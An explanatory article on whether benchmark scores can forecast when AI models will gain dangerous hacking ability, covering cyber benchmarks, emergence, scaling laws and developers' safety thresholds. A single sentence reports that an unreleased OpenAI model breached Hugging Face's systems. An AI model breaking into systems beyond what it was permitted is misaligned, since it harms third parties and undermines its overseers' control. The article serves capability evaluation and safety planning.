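# Can Benchmark Scores Forecast When AI Systems Will Be Able to Hack?

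## What is being forecast, and from what

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and hacking is one of the abilities they watch most closely. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare models. Benchmark scores describe models that already exist, but a developer planning the next model, or a government deciding what to require of it, wants to know whether a system that nobody has yet trained will be able to break into well-defended computers. Forecasting from benchmarks means using existing scores to answer that question.

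OpenAI grades hacking ability against two thresholds, High and Critical, and until August 2026 had placed its strongest models at High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in an unreleased model, Astra. The company had reached that conclusion overnight, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The first public warning came 27 days before the release and relied on tests of a model that already existed. A forecast would have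 had to give that warning earlier, using the scores of weaker models.

### From a training run to harm

A forecast that starts with a training plan and ends with damage in the world passes through five quantities:

training compute → pretraining loss → benchmark score → performance on a realistic task → harm in the world

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The developer sets it in advance, so it is the only one of the five known before training starts. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that the developer held back, so lower is better. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that link compute, model size or data to loss or to a score. Before a model gets its benchmark score, developers train it further and testers put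 a good deal of effort into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and retries to get the model's best performance.

A benchmark score is valid to the extent that it reflects ability at the real task it stands for. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a "translation gap" here. A company can't tell from a high score on a puzzle about taking apart compiled software whether to protect its own software differently or change how it responds to break-ins.

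An AI system's ability to hack also doesn't determine how much harm it will cause. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) splits risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur and estimating the consequences. Choosing a skill to test identifies the hazard, and the score helps estimate the frequency. Testers need other evidence to learn whether attackers will find the skill practical to use and how much damage will follow if they do.

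Each link can hold or fail separately. Loss may fall as a scaling law predicted while the score on a set of hard puzzles stays near chance and then rises sharply, a pattern researchers call emergence. A benchmark is smooth if its scores climb gradually enough for earlier results to predict later ones, and brittle if they jump, stall or shift with small changes in the model or the test. Even a smooth benchmark may consist of puzzles that bear little resemblance to an attack on a defended network. And a model may have the real ability to hack while its developer's safeguards keep most attackers from using it, as OpenAI was counting on when it released Astra.

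If a forecaster gives each of the four links an 80% chance of holding, and the links fail independently, the whole chain has about a 41% chance of holding (0.8⁴). The forecaster can shorten the chain by plotting scores against release dates, which leaves out compute and loss. This assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace, and it still leaves open whether the benchmark is a valid measure of hacking ability.

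### What the tests consist of

Hacking involves at least two skills, and a single score easily hides the difference between them. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). An attacker needs both skills. The common tests cover different parts of the work.

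The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, staged hacking puzzles that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four competitions for human professionals. In one, the model gets a running copy of a small website whose login page requires a one-time password, along with the site's source files. A model that finds and combines two weaknesses in the files gets past the login and reads the flag. A program checks the string the model submits and records 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This scoring gives no credit for partial progress, so *Cybench* also breaks the tasks into smaller questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions on the login puzzle correctly.

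Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without the smaller questions to guide them, the models of 2024 solved no task that had taken that team longer than 11 minutes. Human times are also the basis for a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. By June 2026, Epoch AI considered Cybench essentially saturated by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates them.

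A second family of tests uses flaws from real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws that developers of 188 widely used projects had already repaired. The model receives the code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. Testers then run the input on both versions. It must crash only the unrepaired one, because an input that crashes both has probably triggered a different flaw. Testers can make the cases harder by withholding the description, or easier by adding a record of the crash or the repair itself, so a CyberGym score means little unless the reader knows which setting was used.

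The best systems in CyberGym's original 2025 results reproduced roughly a fifth of the flaws. A year later, Epoch AI suspected that CyberGym, too, was essentially saturated, and that the highest achievable score was below 100% because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test on 920 flaws that covers finding, demonstrating and repairing them.

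Exploit tests begin where CyberGym's main task ends. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an input that triggers a flaw, and the model must extend that input into an attack that runs code the model has no permission to run. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs (520), the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers (185) and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system (193). The model proves it has succeeded by reading a newly generated secret string, which it can do only by gaining the forbidden access. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Testers can run each case with standard defences on or off.

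Being able to crash a program is very different from being able to take control of it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym, by Epoch AI's figures, yet produced working exploits for only 15 of the 898 ExploitGym cases, with two hours for each and defences off. Part of the gap comes from cases that nobody could solve, since the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited this way. If 65% can, about 584 cases are solvable, and the model still solved under 3% of them. Its CyberGym score alone would have given very little indication of how well it would do at exploitation.

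Cyber ranges are the most elaborate of the four kinds. A range is a simulated network in which an attack requires a long sequence of steps across several machines. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs two that Epoch AI includes in its review, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". A complete solution means reaching the final objective, such as control of the whole network, but the institute also measures how many steps a model completes on average. OpenAI has 15 ranges of its own and records a pass if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 81% chance of passing, assuming the attempts are independent.

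*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of cyber ranges, reports that current systems complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks but are far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish. Results also vary a lot between runs, so a single score is a weak basis for a forecast.

Testers can also use knowledge quizzes and uplift studies, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it.

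### Three different forecasts

"When will AI be able to hack?" can mean at least three questions: what the next model will score on a benchmark, when some model will pass a chosen score, or when a model will have an ability in the real world. People often switch between these questions, but the errors in forecasting them follow quite different patterns.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A straight line through those two points gives 125% three months later, which is impossible. Forecasters therefore often work with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can keep rising while the score p levels off below 100%. On that scale, the scores rose from −0.99 to 1.15, and another rise of the same size gives 96%.

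Now suppose that progress runs at half the pace. The forecast for the next score drops only from 96% to 90%, and a forecaster who had said 96% would look fairly good. But the wait until a model passes 90% doubles, from about a month and a half to about three months. Near the top of a benchmark, where the curve is flat, a modest error in the score becomes a large error in the date. (Two data points are no basis for a real forecast; the arithmetic only shows how the errors relate.)

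Neither calculation predicts when a model will gain a real-world ability. OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold, for example, doesn't mention any score. Roughly, a model crosses the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. No percentage on a puzzle test corresponds to that, so someone has to judge which results would count as evidence. Forecasts of abilities are also harder to check than forecasts of scores, because anyone can look up a score, while experts may disagree for months about whether a model has an ability. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI hacking capabilities or tracking how they change.

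### Thresholds and the cost of a late warning

The date of the real-world ability is the one that matters most for developers' safety frameworks, the published policies that tie levels of capability to required protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Testing the finished model can therefore be enough for High, but it comes too late for Critical, which requires a forecast early enough for protections to be in place while the model is training.

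Anthropic built a margin for this into its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy defined capability levels with matching safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning while a dangerous model was still some way off. In October 2024 the company admitted, in a statement still on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer because its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It considered the risk minimal at the time because it saw capabilities improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

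Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and regular risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps that structure. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. GovAI traces parts of California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act to frameworks of this kind.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the disruption short notice can cause. The company paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Many Astra workloads stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. OpenAI was also responding partly to a separate incident,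 in which another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

False alarms also do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's hacking abilities would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If acting too late does harm L and acting needlessly does harm F, early preparation is worthwhile whenever the probability of crossing the threshold exceeds F/(F + L). If acting too late is nine times as harmful, that is 10%. A developer who accepts those estimates should start preparing long before a crossing is forecast to be likely. OpenAI has roughly followed this approach, and in December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model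 could reach High.

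## Why a score can jump while ability grows steadily

When a benchmark score stays near chance and then jumps, a forecaster needs to know whether the jump comes from the models' ability or from the scoring method. If the scoring method caused it, weaker models were already improving, and a different score could have measured their progress. If ability itself rose suddenly, there may have been no earlier improvement to measure.

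### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of jumps in test scores in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Results on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, were even more misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected the architecture was at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without the architectural changes they had proposed.

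A jump does not happen at a fixed amount of compute. A mid-sized PaLM model scored above chance on 14 tasks where larger models trained with more compute had not, possibly because it was trained on better data.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a rule gives a point only when every token is right, slow improvement per token can produce a sudden jump in the score. They scored the GPT-3 family's answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Accuracy jumped with model size when an answer had to match exactly, but performance improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens had to be changed to correct the answer. By adding more test problems, they also found that small models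 that had seemed to fail completely did better than chance even under exact matching.

Much of the earlier evidence for sudden jumps depended on all-or-nothing scoring. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the cases that one researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a jump in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The reconstruction error fell steadily as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

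Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answer as they grew, even while their scores stayed near chance. But jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and the steady gains in probability didn't predict the scale at which a score would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scores also have a threshold, since a model gets no credit for the right option until it assigns that option the highest probability. When they scored Google's LaMDA models on the probabilities themselves, the jumps disappeared.

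They didn't claim that every jump is an artefact, and a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks. Both 2022–23 papers concern models far weaker than today's. The papers are still useful for forecasting because their arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring applies to a hacking test as much as to an addition problem.

### A 32-step attack

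Suppose an attack takes T steps, a model completes each with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the model completes the first two with probability p × p, the first three with probability p^3, and the whole attack with probability p^T. The mean number of steps it completes before the first failure is p + p^2 + … + p^T, which equals p(1 − p^T)/(1 − p). For a 32-step attack this gives:

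| Success rate per step | Full success | Mean steps before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 80% to 90% more than doubles how far it gets into the network. A tester who makes ten attempts and records only full successes will probably miss this progress, because a model at 90% still has about a 71% chance of failing all ten. At 95%, that chance drops to 12%. The record would then show models suddenly completing an attack they had never completed before, even though the gain from 90% to 95% is smaller than the gain from 80% to 90%.

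"The Last Ones", a range run by the AI Security Institute, has 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Under the formula, those results correspond to success rates of 98.4% and 96.3% per step. A difference of about two percentage points per step would be enough to explain why Mythos Preview finished twice as often.

The formula also gives the length of attack a model can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves p^T = s for the number of steps, T, and gets ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the required success rate. Two models that are right 99% and 99.9% of the time per step would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but at s = 50% the first can manage about 69 steps and the second about 693.

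### Where independence fails

The steps in a real attack vary in difficulty. Suppose a model completes each of 31 steps 99% of the time, but a 32nd only 10% of the time. Its full success rate is about 7%. If the next model completes the hard step 60% of the time and is otherwise no better, the full success rate rises to 44%. Nobody could have forecast that rise from performance on the easy steps, and partial credit would help only if the testers looked at the hard step separately.

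An agent can also recover from a mistake, often by trying another exploit when one fails. But mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but without written reasoning, even the best model's share of fully correct runs fell below 50% within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and the models did worse at turn 100 the more errors it contained. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

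A step may also become harder simply because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave an open model chains of simple arithmetic in which each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued. Its success rate halfway through the longer task was therefore already below the 76% or so that someone would predict for all 48 steps by squaring 87%. The longer list of numbers in the prompt seems to have caused most of the drop.

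Evidence from collections of different tasks appears to go the other way. METR, a research organisation, measures the time horizons of AI agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's data fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, just as with p^T. In February 2026, after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the constant rate. Agents did better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate implied.

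A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents appear to become more reliable as they work, even if their failure rate within each task never changes. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of steps on half the tasks and 80% on the other half. Over 32 steps its average success is 36%, and squaring that gives a forecast of 13% for 64 steps. The true figure is 26%, because almost all the successes come from the easy tasks, and the model still completes 53% of those at 64 steps. Zhao proves the stronger result that a success curve of either usual shape, however precisely measured, is consistent with a failure rate that rises within every task.

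So p^T is more useful for explaining why scores jump than for forecasting them. Extrapolating from short tasks will probably underestimate the success rate on long ones when the tasks are varied, but may overestimate it when a single task is made longer.

### From training compute to a score

The formula so far starts from p, but a developer planning a model knows only its training compute. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, supply the missing link by extending the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues. Let L be the part of pretraining loss that training can remove. Scaling laws describe it as a power law in compute, L = A·C^(−α), where A and α are constants that researchers fit to past runs. Loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is e^(−L). If a task needs T correct tokens and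 they are independent, then

accuracy = (e^(−L))^T = exp(−A·T·C^(−α)).

The quantity A·T·C^(−α) measures how much can still go wrong. Each halving of it takes the same multiple of compute, so the halvings are evenly spaced on a logarithmic compute axis. As it falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, accuracy rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The first halving barely changes accuracy, the middle ones add more than 20 points each, and the later ones add progressively less. This S-shaped curve is called a Gompertz curve, and it is steepest at about 37% accuracy. Doubling the length of the task doubles the quantity, so the model needs exactly one more halving to reach the same accuracy. On this axis, accuracy on a longer task therefore starts to climb at a higher level of compute but climbs no more steeply.

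The compute needed for a halving depends on α. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 90 times as much compute under a standard scaling law. At that rate, moving from 10% to 90% accuracy would take about 500 million times as much compute, a far more gradual rise than the jumps Wei and colleagues collected. If α were 0.5, the same gain would take only about 480 times as much. General pretraining loss therefore can't explain the sharp jumps by itself, at least with the usual exponent. Perhaps the few tokens that decide an answer improve faster than the average token, or a task needs several skills that models learn at about the same time.

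In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by fitting the same S-shaped formula directly to accuracy, with separate constants for each benchmark. Their exponent for accuracy doesn't have to match the one for loss.

Two further simplifications matter for hacking. A working exploit can take many forms, so T is better understood as the number of decisions the AI must get right than as a count of tokens. C also leaves out later training and elicitation.

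### Bounded and unbounded measures of one ability

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but other measures of the same ability have no upper limit. Near the top of a benchmark, the error rate ε is approximately A·T·C^(−α), so

log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(A·T).

If ε is the error rate, log(1/ε) rises in a straight line with log compute and has no upper limit. Engineers informally count this quantity in "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on). The length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate also has no upper limit, because it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% adds less than one point to the benchmark score but makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

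Fogelson and colleagues use this to ask whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the leaders. Better chips and algorithms help every developer, even one whose spending never grows. The gap between that developer and the leader eventually closes on any bounded measure, but it can last forever on an unbounded one. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a larger computer would not win more often against humans, but it may still win more games than the phone when the two play each other.

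Both kinds of measure apply to hacking. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms may largely arrive once a model reliably reaches a fixed threshold, such as being able to help a user reproduce a known software flaw. The bounded score is the relevant measure for those harms, and cheaper models will reach the same threshold later. The number of targets an attacker can reach, or the speed of an attack, may have no such limit. A forecaster therefore can't conclude from a score levelling off near the top that hacking ability has levelled off, or from doubling task lengths that models are still getting better at any particular short task.

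### What makes a test smooth or brittle

Designers of hacking tests have chosen very different scoring rules. Epoch AI lists the rules for about fifteen tests in its June 2026 review, including these:

| Test | Tasks | Partial credit | Attempts allowed per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 browser flaws | Yes, out of 16 | 1 |
| AISI cyber ranges | 2 ranges | Yes, by steps | 1 |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws | No | 1 |
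| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | 34 web applications | No | 1 |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench | 405 blockchain programs | No | 8 |
| OpenAI cyber ranges | 15 ranges | No | 16 |

Partial credit does the most to make a score smooth. ExploitBench gives a model credit for each capability it reaches on a ladder of 16, such as reading memory that should be off limits. ExploitGym gives no credit until the model runs forbidden code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches, marking 71 capture-the-flag tasks as solved or unsolved and scoring "The Last Ones" by the share of steps completed. Without partial credit, a forecaster can't tell which of two models that score zero is closer to succeeding. On CyScenarioBench, which counts only fully completed attacks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, while Mythos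 Preview scored 29%.

Even an all-or-nothing test can produce a gradual average if its tasks vary enough in difficulty. Imagine eight tasks that need 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps. At 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% success per step, the average score is 26%, 38%, 50% and 78%. Over the same range, the score on the 32-step task rises from almost zero to 72%. The average climbs more gradually because each task's sharp rise comes at a different point. Cybench benefits from this because its tasks range from minutes to a full day of human work. Fogelson and colleagues note that designers rarely choose the spread of difficulty deliberately, so the shape of a benchmark's curve may reflect which tasks happened to be available.

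A small test adds noise and can hide weak performance. With 15 tasks, the score can only move in steps of nearly 7 points. A model that solves 2% of tasks of a given kind has a 74% chance of scoring zero on 15 of them and a 45% chance of scoring zero on 40, but it would almost certainly solve some out of 898. For scores near 50%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 8 points with 40 tasks and under 2 points with 898. Running the same few tasks many times is a poor substitute for adding more tasks, because it measures performance on those tasks very precisely but provides no information about others.

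Allowing repeated attempts, as OpenAI's best-of-16 rule does, can reveal a rare success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. This gives earlier warning, but the score jumps more steeply and the test saturates sooner. On the 32-step attack, counting the best of 16 attempts gives a score of about 1% when the model completes 80% of steps, 43% at 90% and 97% at 95%.

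Extra attempts help less than this formula implies, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to all succeed or all fail. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data, in which all attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, that figure would have been about 60%.

Guessing also makes low scores hard to interpret. On a four-option quiz, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and small differences around that level are mostly luck. Krajewski and colleagues rescale such scores with (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q is the raw score and Q_random is the score expected from guessing. On the four-option quiz, a score of 40% becomes 20%. When they fit their curves, they also leave out results less than five points above chance because those are too noisy. A model has almost no chance of guessing the answer to a hacking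 test that asks for a secret string, so any success is informative. But a model that is close to succeeding may score no better than one that is far from it.

A test also needs headroom, which is the gap between the best current score and the highest attainable one. Once models close that gap, the test is saturated. The same test can therefore be useful for forecasting one generation of models but not the next.

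### Ceilings below 100%

Scores often have less room to rise than it seems, because some tasks have no valid solution. Epoch AI caps CyberGym at 95% because some of its descriptions are vague, and ExploitGym at 65% because some of its flaws can't be exploited. It divides each raw score by the cap to estimate the share of solvable tasks that a model solved.

On CyberGym, counting only the solvable tasks raises a 90% score to about 95%, which halves the failure rate from 10% to about 5%. The correction is much larger on ExploitGym. With a cap of 65%, a model with a raw score of 60% has solved 92% of what is possible, and its score is about to stall. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would place that model near the middle of an S-curve and predict further gains, perhaps over years, that cannot happen. The forecaster might then mistake the stall for a limit on the models' ability.

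The caps are rough estimates. ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of its cases are solvable, or about 539 to 629 cases. A model that solved 500 would therefore have solved between 80% and 93% of the solvable cases. Epoch AI also suspects that its cap for CyberGym is too high. The instructions don't make clear that a model must trigger the described flaw and no other, and leading models can crash the software in over 95% of cases when any flaw counts. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from misunderstanding the task.

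Forecasters can try to estimate a ceiling from the scores themselves. Krajewski and colleagues did so for three widely used language benchmarks and got ceilings of about 90%, 91% and 95%. This works only once scores have begun to level off. When the best model solves 15 of 898 cases, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on ExploitGym, a curve that ends at 65% and one that ends at 100% will fit the scores about equally well, so someone has to check the tasks to find the ceiling.

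### Smooth scores for the wrong thing

A designer can nearly always get a smoother score by giving credit for something easier. A model that guesses eleven of the twelve characters in a password scores well on a test that counts correct characters, but it still can't log in. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people care about, and the owner of a network may care a great deal whether an intruder gets through 27 steps or all 32. In that case the all-or-nothing score measures the right outcome, though it is hard to forecast, and the smooth score is useful only if someone can work out how the two scores are related.

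A smooth trend in scores also can't make up for a skill that the tests leave out. Most of the hacking benchmarks in Epoch AI's review test exploit development, and in June 2026 Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. A combined score from those tests could rise in a straight line and still give very little information about whether models were getting better at finding flaws.

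## Training experiments: do scores follow from compute?

The most direct way to test whether compute predicts scores is to train a series of models by the same method, varying only their size and the amount of data, and check whether the smaller models' scores predict the larger ones'. Released models are harder to compare because companies change their data and methods at the same time as they add compute. Researchers have run these experiments mostly on language, mathematics and ordinary programming. The results depend heavily on which tasks they chose and which models they left out.

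### GPT-4's coding score

Before it had finished training GPT-4, OpenAI registered a forecast of how the model would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates and fitted a power law:

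−(mean log pass rate) = A·C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI also used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's own code, and that forecast was accurate too.

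The six groups did not include the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI also had to restrict the fit to problems that every model had solved at least once, because it couldn't estimate very low pass rates and a rate of zero has no logarithm. It suspected that the law held for every problem but had no way to check. This is a serious gap for forecasting dangerous abilities, since the tasks of most interest are the ones that small models never solve.

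The forecasts also predict the average of the logarithms of the pass rates, while people usually quote the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its ordinary average is about 46%, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of a 9.5% pass rate. To convert a forecast into the usual score, a forecaster needs to know how widely the problems vary in difficulty.

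OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead this kind of law can predict. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They fitted the law to the models trained with less compute and predicted the score of the one trained with the most. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When a problem counted as solved if any of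 10,000 attempts succeeded, the models had to be within a factor of about 30. OpenAI's earlier forecast had worked across a factor of 1,000, though on problems OpenAI had selected because it could measure them.

Their version of the law adds a constant that lets scores level off below 100%. For a single attempt, the fitted curve levels off at about 14%. But GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, with some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data. The 14% ceiling was therefore a limit of the Pythia models and their training data, and a forecaster who took it for a limit on AI would have been badly wrong.

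Schaeffer and Levi's team also tried predicting pass rates from the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. The constants in the fitted law barely changed even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall. A tester could try the same with hacking by measuring the probability a model assigns to a known working exploit, long before the model can write one. Since an exploit can take many forms, the probability of one version would understate the model's chance of success.

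### When lower loss doesn't raise the score

Many researchers forecast in two stages, first from compute to pretraining loss and then from loss to a score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the second stage. They took results from an earlier study that had trained models on several collections of text and scored them on 46 tasks. They called a task predictable if its scores fell close to a straight line once they had applied a simple transformation to the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met that standard. The other 28 showed five irregular patterns:

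- **Inverse:** the score falls as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction, for example by falling and then rising.
- **Noisy:** the score improves overall, but individual models lie far from the line.
- **Trendless:** the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays low and then climbs steeply, along an S-shaped curve.

An apparently regular trend between loss and test scores can depend on which unseen text researchers use to measure loss. Lourie and his co-authors compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a sentence-completion test called HellaSwag. When they measured loss on text from C4, both groups of models followed the same curve. When they measured it on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared to score much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of questions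 about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. The models and their scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the text used to measure loss had changed.

The format of a test also affects whether its scores follow a trend. A second study trained its own models and tested them on ten of the same tasks, but with different prompts, architectures and sometimes numbers of answer choices. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the first study but followed a predictable trend in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity came from an error in the software used for the first study, which marked the wrong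 answers as correct on one task. Lourie and colleagues left that task out of the comparison.

The 39% describes one collection of tasks, judged by whether they fit one shape of curve, and the analysis didn't measure how far off a forecast would have been. It therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that a new benchmark will be predictable. But it does mean that a forecaster has to demonstrate a regular trend for each test and each training setup, and can't assume one because loss is falling smoothly.

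### From compute straight to the score

 In their December 2025 paper, Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, left loss out altogether and predicted scores directly from compute. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. For each benchmark they fitted

−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the score after the correction for guessing. This is the S-shaped curve from the previous section.

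Curves fitted to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about 2 percentage points. The error ranged from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test with low scores, the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13% of the score.

Suppose a model scores 10% on a test where guessing doesn't help, and α is 0.3. Since −ln(0.10) is 2.30, ten times the compute reduces this quantity to 2.30 × 10^(−0.3) = 1.15, and the score becomes e^(−1.15), or about 32%. The forecast is sensitive to α:

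| α | Score at 10 times the compute | Score at 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 69% |

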